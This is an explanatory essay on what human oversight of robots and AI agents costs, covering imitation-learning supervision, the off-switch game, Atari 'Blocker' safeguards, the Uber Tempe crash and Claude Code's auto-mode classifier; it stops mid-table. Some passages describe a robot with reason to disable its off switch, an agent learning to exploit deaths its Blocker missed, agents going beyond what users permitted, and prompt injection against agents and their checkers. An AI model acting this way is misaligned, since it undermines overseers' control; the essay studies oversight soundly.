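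The difference was large in a physical trial, in which a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Over ten attempts with SafeDAgger's rule, control switched 53 times and the person performed 34 actions, but the robot finished only twice. With LazyDAgger's rule, there were 21 switches and 43 human actions, and the robot finished eight times. LazyDAgger required nine more actions but 32 fewer switches, so its burden on the person was lower if a switch took more than 9/32, or 0.28, of the time needed for one action, as almost any real switch does.

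### Who decides when to step in

The burden formula doesn't count watching the agent, which is most of the supervisor's work under human-gated control, where the human decides when to take over. HG-DAgger, a standard human-gated method, also requires the supervisor to decide when to hand control back.

Watching the robot reduces failures. In the simulated training runs that Hoque and colleagues report for ThriftyDAgger, when a supervisor used HG-DAgger, the robot succeeded in all 83 attempts at threading a ring onto a peg and 124 of 125 attempts at stacking blocks. With ThriftyDAgger, which is robot-gated, it succeeded in 76 of 86 attempts at the ring task and 111 of 120 at the block task. In the cloth trial, Hoque and colleagues attribute both of LazyDAgger's failures to the robot not asking for help when it needed it.

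ThriftyDAgger tries to make the requests more reliable while keeping them within a budget. It works as follows:

1. A person records some demonstrations (30 for the ring task), and the program trains five neural networks on different random samples of them.
2. In each new state, the program compares the actions that the five networks propose. Wide disagreement suggests that the state is unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the variance of the proposals serves as a measure of novelty.
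3. Another network estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal from that state. Risk is one minus this estimate. It picks out states that are familiar but difficult, such as when the ring has jammed against the side of the peg.
4. The supervisor chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps. The program looks back over the states the robot has visited and sets each threshold so that only the top 1% exceed it. Since novelty and risk have separate thresholds, the two together can flag up to about 2%.
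5. The robot asks for help if either measure is above its threshold. It takes control back only when its own proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for visited states.
6. After each episode, the program retrains the policy on the new corrections and recalculates the thresholds.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person then spends helping. Over 10,000 steps of training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor intervened 84 times and performed about 4,150 actions, or 42% of the total. HG-DAgger's supervisor intervened 124 times but performed only about 1,700 actions. By the burden formula alone, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if a switch takes more than about 61 steps.

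Counting the time spent watching reverses this comparison. HG-DAgger's supervisor has to watch all 10,000 steps, although someone already watching needs almost no time to switch. ThriftyDAgger then takes less human time unless a switch takes more than about 70 steps. If a switch takes 20 steps, ThriftyDAgger uses about 5,800 steps of human time, compared with 10,000 for HG-DAgger.

ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger trained policies of similar quality. Working alone on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 57, but HG-DAgger was slightly ahead on block stacking, with 56 successes against 52. When a physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. ThriftyDAgger therefore seems to time human interventions about as well as a person does, without requiring the person to watch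 the robot.

### Three robots and a card game

Not having to watch should help most when the supervisor has other things to do. Hoque and colleagues tested this with 10 people who each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. When no robot needed help, participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. A chime signalled when to switch to the robots. With HG-DAgger, participants didn't play the card game because they had to watch all three robots themselves. Each session lasted 350 steps, and every participant tried all four methods in random order.

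| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Burden in steps if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no card game | 410, plus watching |
| SafeDAgger (robot-gated) | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 676 |
| LazyDAgger (robot-gated) | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 420 |
| ThriftyDAgger (robot-gated) | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 337 |

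The figures are averages per session, and the last column applies the burden formula to them with an assumed delay. ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than the next best method's, and the participants found 58% more pairs. They also reported less mental strain and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger, which made them keep track of three robots at once, or SafeDAgger, which interrupted them so often that they made little progress in the game.

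Even with ThriftyDAgger, the best method, participants spent 365 seconds of a 626-second session (about 58%) controlling the robots. That is 40 seconds per completed task, compared with 81 for LazyDAgger.

With no autonomy at all, the ring task might have taken roughly 45 human actions, since the original demonstrations took about 90 each and actions in the user study moved the robot twice as far. ThriftyDAgger needed about 20 human actions per completed task, HG-DAgger 39, LazyDAgger 43 and SafeDAgger 78. On this rough comparison, only ThriftyDAgger saved much work, and SafeDAgger was worse than manual control. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to all four methods, because an expert recorded the demonstrations and some of the study's participants had no experience with robots.

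The study had only 10 participants, one task and sessions of about ten minutes. It relied on robots that could stop and wait safely until the supervisor was free. A robot arm holding a ring can usually do that, but a car in moving traffic often can't. A robot-gated method is much less attractive if the robot has to request help several seconds before a problem occurs.

### How good the corrections are

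HG-DAgger and similar methods treat the person's corrections as the right actions and copy them. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with eight people who already knew how to control a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The recordings contained about 200,000 steps, including about 40,000 corrections. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how quickly the robot could still reach the goal after any action.

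By this measure, the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, the remaining route to the goal was 3.2 times as long after a corrective action as after the best available one, compared with 1.9 times for actions in recorded demonstrations. About 30% of the interventions left the robot further from the goal than when the person took over.

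These figures probably understate how well the supervisors did. The reference policy's only objective is to reach the goal quickly, so a detour around a vase would count as a mistake. Some supervisors had a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. The controls also didn't let them turn the robot's hand, only move it and close its gripper. Still, an algorithm that copies corrections copies the detours and clumsy moves along with the good advice, so the supervisor's time helps less than the number of corrections would suggest.

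People tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than when it took a bad action. Such a correction shows the robot how to get out of trouble but gives little information about which earlier action caused the trouble.

This is a problem for studies that replace the human supervisor with a program, as Hoque and colleagues did in their simulated tests of LazyDAgger. A program is more consistent than any person. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated a supervisor that reacts to individual bad actions, HG-DAgger appeared to perform better than it did with real people. With a simulated supervisor that reacts to stalled progress, six learning methods ranked in the same order as in the human trials.

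Their own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot learns by trial and error from the task's reward, and gets a small bonus for actions that a person took during an intervention. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass that bonus back to the steps that led to it, so the robot would learn to value the mistakes that made someone intervene. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other includes only the task reward, and the method uses it to judge everything that happens later. The bonus therefore applies only to the correction itself, and its influence fades as interventions become rarer.

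### Physical robots in 2026

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested Q-OIL on physical robots. A single supervisor trained a robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the methods they compared it with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

They measured effort in steps, so the time in hours depends on the robot's speed. Most runs lasted up to 10,000 steps, which would take about 17 minutes of movement at ten steps a second, or nearly three hours at one step a second. Resetting the scene by hand after each attempt takes additional time.

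The harder tests used a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model, which the researchers first adapted with 25 demonstrations per task. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts. It never succeeded with the best of the earlier methods, which combines copying the corrections with trial and error. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, it succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 30% with the earlier method. Q-OIL also needed less help during training. For the backpack task, the supervisor took over 17 times and controlled 18.1% of the steps, compared with 36 times and 25.2% for the earlier method. For the pouring task, the supervisor controlled 10.7% of the steps with Q-OIL and 23.8% with the earlier method.

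A robot that fails three times in ten, or half the time, can't yet work alone. The share of steps under human control also understates the supervisor's workload. The supervisor had to watch for stalls the rest of the time and set up the objects again between attempts, so a run in which they steered for 10.7% of the steps still took all of their time.

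## What it costs to watch an agent with an off switch

A supervisor who only has to stop a robot doesn't need to be able to steer it or know what it should have done instead. But most of the time, they will see nothing worth stopping. Whether watching is a good use of their attention depends on how often the robot would do something harmful, how bad the harm would be, and how reliably they would prevent it.

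### What a person's decision is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The analysis also gives a value for a person's decision to allow or stop an action.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. She knows U, but the robot knows only the values it might have and how probable each one is. Its objective is to get her the best result it can. It has three options:

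- act immediately, without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell her what it intends to do and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Without her help, the robot does best by acting if the average value of the action, E[U], is positive, and by switching itself off otherwise. This is worth max(E[U], 0). If the robot waits and the person is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from waiting is the difference:

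$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

The gain can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad, and positive if either is possible, even when the robot is fairly confident.

The 2016 model does not count the use of the person's attention as a loss. Suppose we add a loss of c, in the same units as U, each time the robot waits for her. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the gain is larger than c.

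For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts without waiting, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it waits and a person stops only the harmful actions, the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain is 4, so waiting is worthwhile only if c is below 4. If each minute of the person's attention adds one unit to c, that means less than four minutes per decision.

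Now suppose the robot improves and the chance of harm falls to 0.01. Acting alone is worth 9.5 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 9.9, so waiting gains only 0.4. Her oversight is now worthwhile only if she spends at most 24 seconds on each decision, although a harmful action is as bad as it was before.

| Chance of harm | Best result without the person | Result with a perfect overseer | Gain from waiting |
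|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (robot switches itself off) | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 0 (acting and switching off are equally good) | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 |

Her decision is worth most at 20%, where the robot is most uncertain whether to act. Above 20%, the robot would switch itself off without her, so she helps by allowing the good actions.

### Overseers who make mistakes

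Suppose the person stops harmful actions with probability q and never stops good ones. When the chance of harm is 0.1, the harmful actions she misses reduce the average payoff by 0.1 × (1 − q) × 40 = 4(1 − q). The average payoff from waiting is therefore 9 − 4(1 − q) = 5 + 4q, which is 4q more than from acting alone. If she catches half the harmful actions, her attention adds 2 per decision, compared with 4 if she catches them all. The next section covers how high q is in practice.

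People also stop actions they should have allowed. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of waiting for someone who makes errors at different rates on good and harmful actions. If the person in the example stops good actions with probability f, she loses another 0.9 × 10 × f = 9f, and the gain becomes 4q − 9f. At a 1% chance of harm, the gain is 0.4q − 9.9f. Even if she then catches every harmful action, she does more harm than good if she blocks more than about 4% of the good ones. The overseer of a fairly safe agent therefore has to block very few good actions while still watching carefully for harmful ones.

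Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for mistakes, but they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In their version, the person allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\tau)}$$

where a larger τ means a more error-prone person. With τ at 10, she would let through only 1.8% of the harmful actions in the example but stop 27% of the good ones. The gain falls from 4 to about 1.5, almost entirely because of needless stops. This may be a reasonable description of someone who considers each decision and sometimes judges it wrongly. It fits monitoring less well, because a person who has looked away from the screen can miss a collision as easily as a scratch.

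If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting for a fallible person is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{override})$$

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of her allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and an override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow U closely, and less when she often overrides a robot that had good reason to be confident. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has information about what it should do that the toddler lacks, so a big red off switch within the toddler's reach would be a mistake.

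If the person's decision is unrelated to U, waiting never helps. Someone who stops half of all actions at random would reduce the value in the original example from 5 to 2.5.

Designers might try to avoid this by making the robot so uncertain that it always prefers to wait, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value for its owner, and that the loss gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from.

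### One decision by a person who is already there

The 2016 model covers a single decision by someone who is already present and paying attention, so it is a poor fit for a robot that works all day. This doesn't much weaken the paper's argument about incentives, but it limits what we can learn from the model about the cost of oversight. A robot that learns from earlier decisions might need the person less and less, but she might also be less reliable by the thousandth decision than at the first.

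Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is one-shot and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. That would require less of her attention but also give her less control.

### Charging the agent for each question

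Checking every action of a fairly safe robot isn't worthwhile, so it makes sense for the robot to wait only when it expects trouble. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which both asking and overseeing have a cost. They add a simple control layer to an already trained agent. At each step, the agent chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so she can't stop an agent that doesn't ask.

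In the main version, the agent and the person share one score. It falls by λ for each unsafe action, by c_ask for each question and by c_over each time the person oversees. In one experiment, λ is 50, and c_ask and c_over are both 0.1. For a single step with a person who always prevents the harm, asking is then worthwhile if 50 times the chance of harm is more than 0.2 (c_ask plus c_over), which means a chance of harm above 0.4%.

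Overman and Bayati prove three main results:

- If the agent does better by going ahead at some step than by asking, the person does no worse. This requires a "potential game", in which one shared function captures what each side gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. It also requires that the part of the person's score outside that function doesn't fall when the agent asks less often.
- Among all the ways for the two to behave that never lead to an unsafe action, at least one has the lowest oversight cost, and neither side can lower the cost further on its own while staying safe. This assumes that perfectly safe behaviour is possible in the first place.
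- If each correction reduces the agent's expected performance on its task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100ε.

When both sides have the same score, the first result is trivial, since anything that improves the agent's score improves the person's too. If each side's score can instead differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the agent's decision to go ahead can leave the person worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, this is 40, nearly as much as the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the agent's objective is already very close to the person's.

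In that experiment, an agent had learned to cross a small grid before the researchers put lava on its usual route. The agent then learned when to ask, and a simulated overseer learned when to oversee. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero. The share of steps on which they asked or oversaw fell from about 50% to 28.2%, which is still a lot of supervision for a short route.

A larger experiment used 144 tasks for software agents, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions are incomplete. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8% and 2.7%, but it was another language model, so the result is weak evidence of how a person would cope. The tasks also guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the overseer stepped in. The experiment therefore tested whether the two models could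 learn when to ask and when to step in, but not whether a person would spot the problem.

### Requests that the person ignores

An agent that asks at the right moment achieves nothing if the person approves the request anyway. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses this problem in a model where each side knows something that the other doesn't. The agent knows whether its proposed action is hazardous, and the person knows how much she would mind the consequences. (A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which the agent's actions don't affect the situations it will face later.)

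In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth +430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She knows only that the chance of a hazard is 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot continue. If she doesn't treat a request as a warning, she will approve it for the same reason. Making a request lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot has no reason to make one, and it pulls the stack down.

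The outcome is different if both of them understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request is then enough to tell her that the grasp is dangerous, and she stops it. The robot still doesn't know whether she is the kind of operator who would want it to stop. If it gives this a probability of b, it should ask when

$$b > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{h - c_{\text{over}}}$$

where h is the harm she would avoid. With overseeing free, the threshold is 100/840, or about 12%. At b = 0.5, the average gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per grasp.

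This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. When the person had to spend c on every action, watching became less worthwhile as harm became rarer, because more of her attention went to safe actions. Tong's robot does the checking itself, so it needs her attention only when it has found something. This is the best argument for letting the agent decide when to involve a person.

Tong's results are purely theoretical, and they assume that the robot recognises every hazard and has the same goal as the operator. That is a lot to assume about an agent that needs an off switch. The threshold comes from a simplified case with two kinds of shelf, two kinds of operator and no connection between shelf and operator.

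Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn to take the danger seriously. If the shelf stays broken and the robot keeps using it, each use has a 90% chance of causing an accident that only a hazard could explain, so one toppled stack or dropped item would usually convince her. The robot could also ask every time, even though she will ignore its first request. Tong shows that always asking is better than never asking if b is above the earlier threshold divided by γ, which is about 13% when γ is 0.9.

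### A person watching every frame

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how long a person had to watch an agent before a program could take over. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, which they defined as anything the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't manage this, because it has to try a harmful action, or something like it, to find out that it is harmful. Their method has three stages:

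1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions, since a needless block is better than a missed catastrophe.
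3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the agent mustn't move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it mustn't shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it mustn't lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment without being any good at the game. Two of the paper's authors watched the agent.

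Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, a miss rate of about 2% compared with an unsupervised agent. That rate would be good enough for many household chores, but the aim was to prevent every catastrophe.

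An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well at first, but late in training the agent reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Some deaths earn extra points in this game, so training rewarded the agent for finding any that the Blocker didn't recognise. The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and trained the Blocker again, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The correction took very little human time, but they knew it was needed only because they were still checking the results.

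The Blocker has to stay in place after the agent has learned the game. When the researchers penalised the Pong agent for catastrophes without blocking them, it never completely stopped causing them. Even a skilled agent attempted about one per 100 episodes, because its neural network periodically lost what it had learned about the penalty. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off both further learning and the randomness in the agent's choices. An agent that keeps learning while in use may therefore need a permanent safeguard.

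The same Pong Blocker also worked for agents with different designs, including one that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden area, and it prevented every catastrophe in these tests. A single 4.5-hour session can therefore protect many agents, which greatly reduces the human time needed per agent. In the formula for human time, the session moves from the continuing time to the set-up time F. Road Runner shows the risk of counting it that way, since a Blocker that fails later needs more human time.

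### Why safer agents make examples dearer

The time a person spends overseeing the agent is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from, N (which stands here for catastrophes instead of agents). If the person sees ρ observations for every catastrophe, they have to look at ρ × N observations altogether. The human time C is therefore

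$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time per observation. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Each example of a catastrophe took the person a little over two minutes to collect.

The examples took so little time to collect because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden area. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, each example would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Collecting all 120 would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days without a break, or 67 working weeks of 40 hours.

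The person does the same work on each frame in both cases. But a safer agent makes fewer mistakes, so the person has to watch for longer to record each one. Improving the agent therefore makes it harder to train a program to take over from the person. It also makes watching less valuable in the meantime, because each frame is less likely to contain anything worth stopping. Watching for 22 hours to prevent one mistake would be well worth it if the agent would otherwise hit a pedestrian, but not if it would drop a sock.

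An agent this safe may not need a Blocker when the possible harms are mild. For serious harms, Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a similar environment might not behave as carefully in the new one, and the designer can't be sure beforehand.

Catastrophes can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room where it could fall. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, to watch them all. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed, watching them would take about 2,800 hours.

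They suggest several ways to reduce the time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces N. An agent that explores aggressively at the start reduces ρ, because it runs into more catastrophes while the person is watching. Agents that learn faster can have the opposite effect, since they soon stop making the mistakes that the Blocker needs as training examples. The person could also take a break while the agent is far from danger, but then something else has to recognise every new hazard in time to call them back. None of this helps if the task moves too fast for a person to intervene and nobody can slow it down.

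### Making each label cheaper

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method on five simulated movement tasks and reduced both t and ρ. Each label took a person about 0.1 seconds, because they only had to mark whether the agent had hit an obstacle or crossed a boundary and didn't have to think ahead. To keep catastrophes common while collecting labels, the researchers hid the penalty from the agent so that it wouldn't quickly learn to avoid the obstacle. They also sometimes started the agent near the obstacle.

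The human phase still took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is 108,000 to 180,000 labels, compared with about 20,000 in the Pong experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the time saved came from quicker labels, not fewer of them.

The method also gets more protection out of the labels. Before each action, the agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict the next few steps, up to ten in these tasks. If the classifier recognises a catastrophe in the prediction, a planning program chooses a safer action. This works for a vehicle that brakes slowly, where blocking the last action before a crash would be too late. The person only has to label the crash, because the program works out when to brake.

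In the simplest tasks, which involved moving a puck around a forbidden area, this almost eliminated catastrophes during training. A version of the method from "Trial without Error", with the same classifier, worked well only when the puck could stop immediately. Looking ahead replaced human effort with computation, although the designer still had to choose a suitable distance for each task. Keeping ρ low would be harder outside a simulation, because starting a physical robot next to an obstacle, with no penalty for hitting it, risks the damage that the overseer is there to prevent.

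### The legal duty to provide a stop function

The law will require a way to stop some agents, whatever it costs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

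The duty won't cover every autonomous agent. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to run with little supervision.

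## Whether overseers keep paying attention

A legal requirement for a stop button doesn't ensure that the person beside it pays attention. People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also tend to monitor automated systems inadequately, typically because the systems seldom fail. This is called automation complacency.

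Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured the vigilance decrement in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw it. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

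A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues later found that the decline depended on the kind of judgement people had to make and on how quickly events followed one another. Mackworth's figures therefore don't apply directly to someone watching a robot. His volunteers also had a signal to find every two and a half minutes on average, whereas a fairly safe agent might run for days without doing anything harmful.

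### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed record of where the operator was looking.

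She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it did not start emergency braking then because Uber had designed it to rely on the operator. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

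About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could still respond to an alert, but this time it came too late. Robot-gated oversight has the same weakness because it relies on the robot to alert the human in time.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so there was normally little for an operator to do. But she was also deliberately breaking company rules by streaming a show. We can't infer from this crash how often an operator who was trying to concentrate would have missed the pedestrian.

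Uber could have found out that operators were looking away. It had cameras pointing at them, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. When testing resumed, Uber put the second operator back and installed a system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these changes a start on fixing the problem. With the second operator, each hour of driving took two operator-hours instead of one, not counting the supervisor's work.

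### A dangerous command among routine prompts

People often oversee software agents by answering approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined, and points out that a single coding task can trigger dozens. Most of the commands are harmless, so the user is looking for a rare event, much as Mackworth's volunteers were.

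In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier built on a language model decides whether a command can run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

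Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier because they refused about 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

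Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like declining vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous commands were timed at random. If they weren't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

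Fatigue can't be the main explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it without realising what it would do. A break might help an inattentive reviewer, but not one who doesn't recognise a dangerous command.

The experiment has important limitations. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers weren't working in their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and needless refusals hold up work too.

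Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also emphasises the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. His main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file it reads. Anthropic reports that, in tests it commissioned from another company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looks like an ordinary part of the job, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

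### What the classifier misses

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, the agent in auto mode can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check by the classifier. For riskier actions, the classifier, a language model, first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

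The longer second check makes auto mode much less disruptive but lets more harmful actions through. Across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it reduced the share of actions blocked needlessly from 8.5% to 0.4%. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second check could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

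In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are a reason to keep people involved, because a request often leaves out things that only the user knows. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

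The classifier has improved since that post, at least against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It conceded in the earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

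### The cost of each catch

Clicking through prompts takes little time per prompt, but a lot of time per harmful action caught. If a reviewer spends t seconds on each prompt, a share p of prompts are dangerous, and the reviewer catches a share q of those, the average human time per catch is

$$\frac{t}{p \times q}$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to review. A perfect reviewer would catch one dangerous command every 1.4 hours or so. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of them, the testers' overall rate, would take 10.2 hours per catch and approve more than six dangerous commands for each one refused.

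| Reviewer | Seconds per prompt | Dangerous commands caught | Human time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
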